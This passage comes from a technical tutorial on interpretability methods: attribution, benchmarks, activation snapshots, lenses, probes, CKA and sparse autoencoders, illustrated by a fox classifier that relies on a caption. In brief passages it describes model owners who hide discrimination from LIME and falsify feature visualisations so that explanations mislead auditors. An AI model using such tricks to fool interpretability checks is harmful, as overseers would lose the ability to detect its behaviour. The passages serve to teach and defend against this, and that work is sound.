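3. Run each method again with many more samples or steps to find out how large its approximation error is.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave no difference that could explain it.

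In the fox example, the two methods differ at the first step, because integrated gradients scored pixels and Grad-CAM scored the coarse grid of a late layer. A developer who applies the protocol strictly will rarely reach its last step, since two methods that share all these choices are nearly the same. The protocol can show why two heatmaps differ, but the developer still has to decide which of the two quantities to use.

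Another response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the explanations differ. This changes the model, so it does not help with a network already in use, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### What a score leaves open

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input feature changed a little. They may want to know whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot guarantee a better answer to such questions than guessing.

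The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear has a narrower meaning here. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

Take an input x, an input feature j and a distance δ. Let g⁽⁰⁾ and g⁽¹⁾ be two ways in which the output might respond when xⱼ moves by up to δ, for instance by rising or by falling. The set F⁽⁰⁾ contains all models that respond like g⁽⁰⁾, and F⁽¹⁾ contains all models that respond like g⁽¹⁾. A user sees only the scores Φ(f) and applies some rule h, which gives the probability of answering "g⁽¹⁾". The worst-case specificity and sensitivity of the rule are

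Spec = smallest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all f in F⁽⁰⁾

Sens = smallest value of h(Φ(f)) over all f in F⁽¹⁾

The theorem states that, for every rule,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Flipping a coin and ignoring the scores gives 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem has two conditions. The input feature must be able to vary continuously around x, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside that range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second condition.

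The proof works because the scores do not constrain the function near the input. If a model depends on only one input feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), and the slope at x does not appear in this formula. One can therefore choose any behaviour near x and bend the function further away until the score takes any desired value. The following functions of one input feature show this for the input 1 and the baseline 0:

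| Function | Score from any complete method | Plain gradient | Output if x rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | rises |
| min(1.5x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 | falls |
| min(1, 1.25x) | 1 | 0 | stays the same |
| \|x − 0.5\| | 0 | 1 | rises |

A score of 1 is compatible with all three responses, and the output can still depend on an input feature whose score is 0. Integrated gradients handles saturation by using the function's behaviour far from x, so its score does not give the slope at x.

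The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete, or to models known to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient answers these questions perfectly if the change is small enough, although it can fail for larger changes. Complete scores can still be useful for the question they were designed to answer, which is how to divide the total change in the model's output from baseline to input among the features.

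The result also concerns the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising an input feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments changed one pixel at a time, and people reading a heatmap usually want to know about a region.

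### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For a single input feature, they describe a test that evaluates the model at n random points within a distance δ. If the output never changes in that range, the test never raises a false alarm. If it changes by at least ε somewhere, the test detects this with probability

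1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is an upper limit on how steep the model can be. With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of input features that vary together, and ten of them need roughly 20,000. The test also requires a value for L, which a developer seldom knows for a real network.

The question about the caption is much easier because the developer only needs to compare each photograph with the caption and with it painted over. Running the model on both versions measures the caption's effect on the output. The developer can repeat this for all the captioned fox photographs and then paste the caption onto photographs of badgers. Integrated gradients with the painted-over baseline would only divide the same difference in output among the pixels.

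A developer can test the caption directly only after suspecting it. A heatmap is useful before then because it can suggest a region to test, even if its scores do not predict the result of the test.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Input features that carry nearly the same information, such as an applicant's income and ratio of debt to income, are called *collinear*. A network can rely on either, and the seed may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to rankings of input features by their importance over a whole dataset, such as the average size of their Shapley values. They prove that no such ranking can have all of these properties:

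- *Faithful*: it matches the importances in the model it describes.
- *Stable*: it stays the same when somebody retrains the model with another seed.
- *Complete*: it places every input feature above or below every other. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The proof needs one assumption, the *Rashomon property*, which here means that some equally good models rank two collinear input features in opposite orders. Suppose the features are income and debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one first, say income, and a stable ranking keeps it first for every retrained model. But at least one of those models relies more on debt ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues also verified the result in the proof checker Lean.

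How common this is depends on the data and the type of model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, one of two correlated features can receive up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. For ρ = 0.8, this is about 2.8 times. In neural networks, the ratio depends on the initial weights.

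The way out is to give up complete rankings and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues' method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages their importances. For each pair of input features, it then computes

Z = mean difference in importance / (s / √M)

where s is the standard deviation of that difference across the models. If Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the method treats the order of the pair as unreliable. With 25 or more models, the order of a pair changed in fewer than 1% of repetitions.

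A feature ranking averaged over networks trained with different random seeds describes what the training procedure tends to produce. That suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data, or a bank that retrains its model every month. A developer investigating one deployed network needs that network's own scores, even if another seed would have given different ones.

Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, because integrated gradients has both properties. The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that have both.

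### Deletion and insertion tests

Benchmarks meant to help choose between methods measure faithfulness. Most use a form of *deletion test*, which removes the highest-scoring parts of an input first and records how fast the output falls. An *insertion test* starts from a blurred or blank image, adds the highest-scoring parts first and records how fast the output rises. Each result is summarised by the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion if the method is good.

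Deletion tests run the network on images unlike any in its training data. If a test blackens parts of a fox's face, the "fox" score may fall because those pixels mattered, or because the black patches resemble a badger's stripes. The result also depends on whether the test replaces pixels with black, grey or a blur.

A model's owner can exploit the altered inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly on these inputs, so the explanations showed no sign of discrimination.

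One remedy, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images as well as the test images, then trains a new network. Because this network has been trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information. ROAR needs a training run for every method and every amount of deletion, and it tests the retrained network rather than the one under investigation. The new network can also use the shape of the gaps, for example by identifying a fox from a fox-shaped hole. *ROAD* (remove and debias) avoids retraining and fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels, which makes their outline harder to detect.

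Some benchmarks instead compare the heatmap with a box a person has drawn around the object. If the network relies on the caption, such a benchmark would penalise a method that correctly highlights the caption.

### Why benchmarks name different winners

The largest comparison is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It tests 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, three measure how simple the heatmap is, and six measure how stable it is under small changes to the input.

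No method ranked near the top everywhere. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with *Expected Gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the data. They describe it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, but in their own table its average faithfulness rank for point clouds was 8.0 out of 14. On photographs, it came last for simplicity, though they warn that their simplicity metrics treat every pixel separately and so penalise methods that highlight whole regions.

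The metrics often contradicted each other. On photographs, integrated gradients ranked 5th of 17 in the insertion test and 14th in the deletion test. For four methods, including occlusion and gradient times input, the metrics agreed in only about 27% of cases significantly better than random rankings would. A study that reports one or two metrics can therefore favour almost any of these methods.

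Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, asked whether a ranking from one setting holds in another. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight methods in 26 settings, which combine six convolutional networks, four image datasets and two deletion tests. One test removes the most relevant pixels first and the other removes the least relevant first. Duan and colleagues called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8:

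| What changed between the two settings | Strongly correlated rankings |
|---|---|
| Network design | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Replacing simple deletion with ROAD did not produce a strong correlation in any of the comparisons. Rankings were much steadier between checkpoints of the same training run.

Gradient times input scored highest over all 26 settings, at 2.32, just ahead of integrated gradients at 2.07. The difference between two scores estimates the log-odds that one method beats the other, so gradient times input would beat integrated gradients in roughly 56% of settings. That is a weak reason to prefer it for a particular network. In LATEC, its median faithfulness rank on photographs was only 7 out of 17. Meta-Rank did not include Expected Gradients.

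LATEC and Meta-Rank also seem to disagree about whether rankings carry over. Klein and colleagues found that they usually do between datasets and network designs, as long as the type of input stays the same. The results probably differ because LATEC combines many results before ranking the methods, which evens out the variation that Duan and colleagues measured between single settings. Meta-Rank is closer to the situation of someone with one network and one dataset.

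Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the network more closely in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*. They trained three convolutional networks, the simple VGG16, ResNet50 and the modern ConvNeXt-Tiny, and applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT to 90 checkpoints. CRAFT finds recurring patterns in a layer's activations and scores how much each pattern contributes to the prediction.

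No relationship held across all the paper's metrics. As accuracy rose, two of CRAFT's faithfulness measures improved for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for VGG16, while Grad-CAM's faithfulness showed no consistent trend for any network. Explanations were most stable for ConvNeXt-Tiny with Grad-CAM and for VGG16 with CRAFT. The paper's abstract links further training of the two more complex networks to more stable explanations, but the detailed results mostly show the opposite.

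### Tests with a known answer

All of these benchmarks test explanations for networks whose workings nobody knows, so there is no correct heatmap to compare the explanations with. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut in a text classifier's training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and verify that the trained model uses it. They then check which attribution methods rank that word near the top. XAI-Units, a 2025 benchmark, applies the same idea to generated networks with known internal mechanisms, such as an interaction between two input features.

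The fox developer could do this too, by training a second classifier on photographs labelled as captioned or uncaptioned. That classifier would have to rely on the caption, whatever the animal. After confirming this by adding and removing captions, the developer could discard any method that fails to highlight the corner where the caption appears. A method that passes might still miss the caption in the original network, which relies on both the caption and the fox's appearance.

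## Recording a layer's activations and reading what they encode

Attribution may show that the caption raised the "fox" score, but not what the network's layers computed from the caption. To find out which layers encode the caption, the developer has to record activations for many photographs and then find a way to read them.

### Taking the snapshot

1. Choose the inputs. The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a software guide, considers a few thousand enough for most purposes.
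2. Choose the layers. The guide recommends three to five at most, starting with an early, a middle and a late one.
3. Choose the positions. A language model's layer produces one vector per token, and a convolutional layer produces one for each place in a grid over the image. The developer can keep all of them, average them or keep one, such as the vector at the last token.
4. Capture the activations. The developer attaches a *hook* to each chosen layer, a piece of code that copies the layer's output during the forward pass. The network must be in evaluation mode, which switches off the random elements of training.
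5. Save each vector with a record of its input, position, layer and checkpoint. Without this record, nobody can later match the vectors to labels or compare two layers.

Several mistakes in recording activations produce no error message. "Layer 15" of a transformer can mean the output of its attention step, the output of its feed-forward step, or the sum that the whole block passes on, and these are different vectors. In the Kempner Institute's software, each forward pass overwrites the activations recorded from the previous one, and a hook on a module with an unusual output format captures nothing.

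The choice of which positions to keep affects how many vectors come from the caption. Suppose a layer has a grid of 14 × 14 positions and the caption covers four of them. If the developer keeps one random position from each of the 2,000 captioned photographs, only about 40 vectors will come from the caption.

### What the chosen inputs can show

The easiest way to interpret a unit is to sort the inputs by its activation and look at the top ten. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the last layer of BERT, a language model, with sentences from four collections. For one unit, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about what songs mean. For the same unit, the top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

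This unit was typical. Each unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for single units, but also in 82% of the lists for random directions in the layer, compared with 14% for sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these results by the layout of the activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects that theme, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis on several datasets.

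An activation snapshot taken only on the fox collection's uncaptioned photographs cannot reveal anything about captions. Adding the captioned photographs is not enough, because they all show foxes, so any difference in the activations may come from the animal. The developer needs photographs of foxes and badgers, each with and without the caption, which means pasting the caption onto badger photographs and painting it out of fox photographs.

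### Principal components and two-dimensional maps

Each activation vector h from a layer of 512 units is a point in 512 dimensions. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which these points vary most. It subtracts the average vector, then finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises the variance of h · v. Each later direction is the one with the most variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two components shows the largest linear variation in the layer.

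The largest variation in the activations may not be the variation of interest. If the caption shifts the activations by one unit in some direction and the size of the animal shifts them by ten in another, the plot will show size. This effect can be extreme in language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that two dimensions in Pythia 12B had such high variance that they dominated the statistics of every layer from the fourth onwards.

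*t-SNE* and *UMAP* are nonlinear methods that place the vectors on a plane so that near neighbours in the layer mostly stay neighbours. The axes, the sizes of clusters and the distances between clusters have no reliable meaning, and the result depends on the settings. A separate cluster of captioned photographs on such a map is a reason to examine the original vectors, where the gap may be larger or smaller than it looks.

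### Feature visualisation and activation atlases

*Feature visualisation* makes a picture of what activates a unit most strongly:

x* = the image x that maximises a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation. The program starts with random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. Done without restrictions, this often yields uninterpretable images, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). Researchers therefore add constraints, for example that the activation must survive small changes to the image such as shifts, or that the image must not contain too much fine-grained noise. Part of what a viewer sees comes from these constraints.

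Real photographs often explain a unit better than synthetic images do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people chose which of two images activated part of a network more strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing natural ones. A larger study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested whether synthetic and natural images help people recognise what in an image causes a high activation. Synthetic images gave no significant advantage over natural or even blurred ones, and online participants were 66% to 67% accurate with every type.

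Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these synthetic images as it processes photographs. For class units in Inception-V1, an image classifier, they compared the activations that a class's visualisation and its photographs produced in every layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored about 0, so an image synthesised for "cat" activated those layers no more like a cat photograph than a photograph of another class would.

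A model's owner can also falsify its feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and changes a unit's behaviour depending on which it receives. They could then make the visualisations show whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They recommend using feature visualisation alongside real examples to find hypotheses, not to confirm them.

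An *activation atlas* combines a two-dimensional map with feature visualisation to give an overview of a whole layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built one as follows:

1. Run a million photographs through the network and keep the vector at one random position in each.
2. Use UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
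4. Synthesise an image for each average, and label it with the class it supports most. The label comes from multiplying the vector by the gradient of each class score.

One atlas cell that supported "great white shark" looked like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's mouth. This only suggested that a baseball could mislead the network, but pasting one onto a photograph of a grey whale confirmed it by changing the network's answer to "great white shark". Ten hand-picked patches of this kind, each tested on 1,000 photographs, changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five.

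For the fox classifier, a cell that shows letters and supports "fox" would be such a hint, but it could easily be missing from the atlas. Carter and colleagues left out positions at the edges of the image, where the caption sits, and they warn that averaging over a badly chosen grid can hide important features. Atlases are also hard to compare across layers or networks, because similar features appear in unrelated places in each one.

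### Lenses for language models

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens*, introduced in 2020, applies the same final step to the vector h from an earlier layer:

Logit lens: W_U · norm(h)

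In the logit lens, the highest scores show which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. The method assumes that early layers encode information in the same format as the last one. This holds reasonably well in GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that the method fails in several newer models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top result was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo, the results were systematically biased towards some words until the end of the network.

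Their *tuned lens* corrects the format by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

Tuned lens: W_U · norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to match the lens's predictions to the model's final output as closely as possible, which requires only unlabeled text. The tuned lens's predictions were much closer to the final output than the logit lens's.

Matching the final output can also be a fault. If a model works out an intermediate result and then the answer, a lens trained on the answer may show it too early and never show the intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this and found even the logit lens more useful for following a computation. Their *Jacobian lens* has no training target. It measures how a small change to a layer's vector would affect the final vectors at the same position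 t and all later positions t′, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Jacobian lens: W_U · norm(Jh)

The top tokens are words that the vector tends to make the model produce now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, although the model wrote none of these. The readout switched to the next piece of the copied sentence in the last few layers.

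The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. It also captures only a small part of each activation. When Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into a part the lens can read and a remainder, the readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, so a PCA plot could easily have missed it. But swapping the readable part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

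The theory behind the lens is still developing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the lens approximates the best possible linear readout, with errors where the network is nonlinear or the activations are not normally distributed. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the method could not be reproduced on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

*U-Space* (2026) notes that a lens's averaged Jacobian is specific to one checkpoint, so anyone using a lens needs to know which checkpoint it was made for. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, refitted the lens for its Gemma model because the available one came from a version without instruction training. It also measured how often the name of interest appeared among the top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for a control name. A long list of tokens nearly always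 contains something that fits, so a readout without such a comparison is easy to overinterpret.

Other methods have a language model describe the vector. *Patchscopes* inserts the vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector encodes, and *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about such vectors. Barez and colleagues report that a describing model often reconstructs the original input from the vector and then guesses the answer from that input. A fluent description may therefore reflect the original input and little of what the layer computed.

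### Training a probe

A lens can only express a layer in terms of the model's own outputs. The fox classifier has two outputs, so a lens could show that a layer leans towards "fox" but not that it encodes the caption. With a probe, the developer can test for any property they have labels for.

A *linear probe* for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the layer's vector, p is the estimated probability of "yes", and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples while the network itself stays fixed. The developer then measures accuracy on photographs that the probe has not seen. The captioned and uncaptioned versions of a photograph should both go into the training set or both into the test set.

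The labels must not coincide with another difference between the images. If the developer trained the probe on 2,000 captioned foxes and 2,000 uncaptioned badgers, the probe could reach 100% accuracy by telling the animals apart. If both animals appear equally often with and without captions, identifying the animal doesn't help, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Where the curve rises, the information has become easier to extract with a linear classifier. A complete later layer cannot contain information about the photograph that the earlier one lacks, because each layer of the fox classifier computes its output from the layer before. In a transformer, however, the vector at a single position can gain information from other positions through attention.

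A linear probe's low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing, since the layer may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read. A probe with its own hidden layer might find it. But the more powerful a probe is, the more it can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer. For example, a photograph's pixels contain the information needed to identify the animal in it, but a probe powerful enough to extract that information would itself be an image classifier.

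### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising each word and memorising its label. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between the two accuracies:

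Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Making the hidden layer very small reliably helped prevent this, but dropout, the usual method for restraining such probes, did not.

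Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have scored higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

The same problem can arise with photographs. Suppose the animal pictures come from 100 camera sites, each in woodland or on farmland, and the developer wants to know whether a layer encodes the habitat. A probe could learn to recognise each site from its background and memorise the habitat. For the control task, the developer tosses a coin for each site and gives all its photographs the resulting label. The label has to belong to the site, because a separate coin toss for every photograph would leave nothing to memorise that helps on new photographs. Two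 probes on the same layer give these invented results:

| Probe | Habitat | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden layer | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Linear | 85% | 55% | 30 |

The first probe is more accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the layer encodes habitat. It learned arbitrary labels for the sites almost as well as the real ones, so it could have reached nearly all of its 92% accuracy by memorising sites. The linear probe did little better than guessing on the arbitrary labels, so it must have found something that woodland sites have in common, although that might be dim light instead of trees. The developer could also test both probes on sites left out of the training set, where memorising cannot help.

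*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) evaluates numerical predictions with the ratio 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task). With the error rates here, this gives 1 − 8/12 = 0.33 for the first probe and 1 − 15/45 = 0.67 for the second, which supports the same conclusion.

When selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy is not enough to determine whether the layer encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone, because the activations may themselves contain information that helps with the random labels. Its method scored 74% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in ELMo's first layer and 65.2% in the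 second, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe.

A control task also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, which indicates that they used information other than position.

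### What a probe settles

A selective probe that works on new data shows that a property can be read from a layer, at least for inputs like the ones tested. Sometimes that is all an analyst needs to know. For example, a bank that stores its credit model's activations may need to know whether somebody could recover an applicant's sex from them, even if the model doesn't use that information.

For the fox classifier, it matters whether later layers use the caption. A probe may read the caption from a layer with 99% accuracy even if no later layer uses it, as happened with the counts that Huang and Chang found in a vision transformer. The other readings in a snapshot, including the maps and the lists of top examples, don't show whether the caption is used either. To find out, the developer has to change the activations and watch the output. The developer can start by changing them along the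 probe's direction w, in the layers where its accuracy is high.

### Comparing two layers or two networks

Sometimes the question is how similar two layers are overall, for instance after further training or with a different seed. Comparing them unit by unit fails because unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids this by comparing which inputs each layer treats as similar. Let X and Y be the activations of the two layers for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Then

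CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if somebody rotates a layer's activations or multiplies them all by the same number, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. The rows must be in the same order, which is one use for the record kept with the snapshot.

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the highest variance. Suppose two layers have two units each. The first unit encodes the animal's size in both layers, with a standard deviation of 10. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and encodes the caption in one layer and something unrelated in the other. CKA is then 0.9999. If instead the second unit encodes the caption in both layers and the first units are unrelated, CKA is 0.0001. Belrose and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing the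 layers of Pythia 12B with a related measure. Two outlier dimensions dominated the result, and they could see that the layers change gradually with depth only after removing those dimensions.

Too few inputs make CKA too high. With two inputs, it is always 1 if each layer responds differently to them. For two unrelated layers, each with p units whose activations are independent random numbers, CKA on n inputs is about p / (n + p), or 0.67 with 4,096 units and 2,048 inputs. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions, so the error tends to be smaller. The developer can estimate the error by shuffling the rows of Y and computing CKA again.

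The CKA score also depends on which inputs the snapshot contains. Two fox classifiers may have a CKA close to 1 on uncaptioned photographs and still process captions differently. To find out whether both encode the caption, the developer can train a separate probe on each classifier's activations, using the same set of captioned and uncaptioned photographs.

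## Splitting a layer into features that can be named

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought to label, so a developer who has never noticed the caption will not train a probe for it. To find such properties, researchers try to list what a layer represents using only its activations, then name the entries. Each entry is a *learned feature*, a pattern that the network represents internally.

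### Why single neurons seemed unsuitable

The simplest list of features has one entry for each unit, or *neuron*, in the layer. Early studies of image networks found some neurons that matched recognisable things, but many appeared to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. One well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To count a neuron as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affects the model's behaviour in both cases.

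The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the layer, nearly at right angles to the others. This works as long as few features are present at once. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations may be negative, and represents three features:

- caption: (1, 0)
- snow: (−0.5, 0.87)
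- night: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit stands for a single feature. A photograph with only a caption produces the activations (1, 0). Their dot product with each direction is 1 for caption and −0.5 for the other two, so a later layer that ignores negative values detects only the caption. If the photograph also shows snow, the values for caption and snow are both 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the later layer can't detect any of them.

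Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles but do not line up with the neurons. If caption is (0.71, 0.71) and snow is (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, although the layer has as many neurons as features. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that a layer holds more features than neurons.

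### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the list has to be longer than the number of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network that learns such a list while the original network stays fixed:

1. The researcher records the layer's activation vectors h for a large set of inputs.
2. An *encoder* turns each vector into a much longer one, the *sparse code* z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), in which most entries should be zero.
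3. A *decoder* rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + b. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the layer and represents one learned feature. The entry zᵢ gives the strength of feature i in this input.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|, averaged over the recorded vectors.
5. A person or a language model looks at the inputs on which each feature is strongest and writes a label for it.

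The first term of the loss measures the SAE's error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making every zᵢ smaller and every column longer, without using fewer features.

Training penalizes the strengths of active features because their count, though a more direct measure of sparsity, does not change when a strength changes slightly and so provides no gradient. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths, an effect called *shrinkage*. If a single feature has true strength a and estimated strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE estimates a strength of 1 as 0.8 and misses any feature weaker than 0.2.

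Newer versions avoid this. A *Top-k* SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues recommend Top-k when computing time is short, with k usually between 32 and 150. JumpReLU reconstructed activations best at the same sparsity, but it needs more tuning. Better reconstruction also does not reliably make an SAE more useful.

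The other choice is the width of the code. An SAE eight times as wide as a layer of 512 units has 4,096 features. Barez and colleagues report factors of 2 to 4 for early layers of language models, 4 to 8 for middle layers and 8 to 16 for late ones, though these are only rules of thumb. Nobody knows how many features a real layer has, and a wrong guess can badly hurt the results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data built from 128 known features. A Top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

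The labels need testing too, since top examples are as weak a basis for labelling a feature as for labelling a single unit. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a better label predicts whether the feature will be active on new inputs, including near misses. For example, a feature labelled "the wildlife agency's caption" should be inactive on photographs with a date stamp in the same corner. If it is active on them, "printed text" would be a more accurate label.

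### Known failures of sparse autoencoders

*Dead features* are dictionary entries that almost never become active. Barez and colleagues put them at 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. They are easy to find by counting how often each feature is active. Restarting them during training, using inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, brings some back into use.

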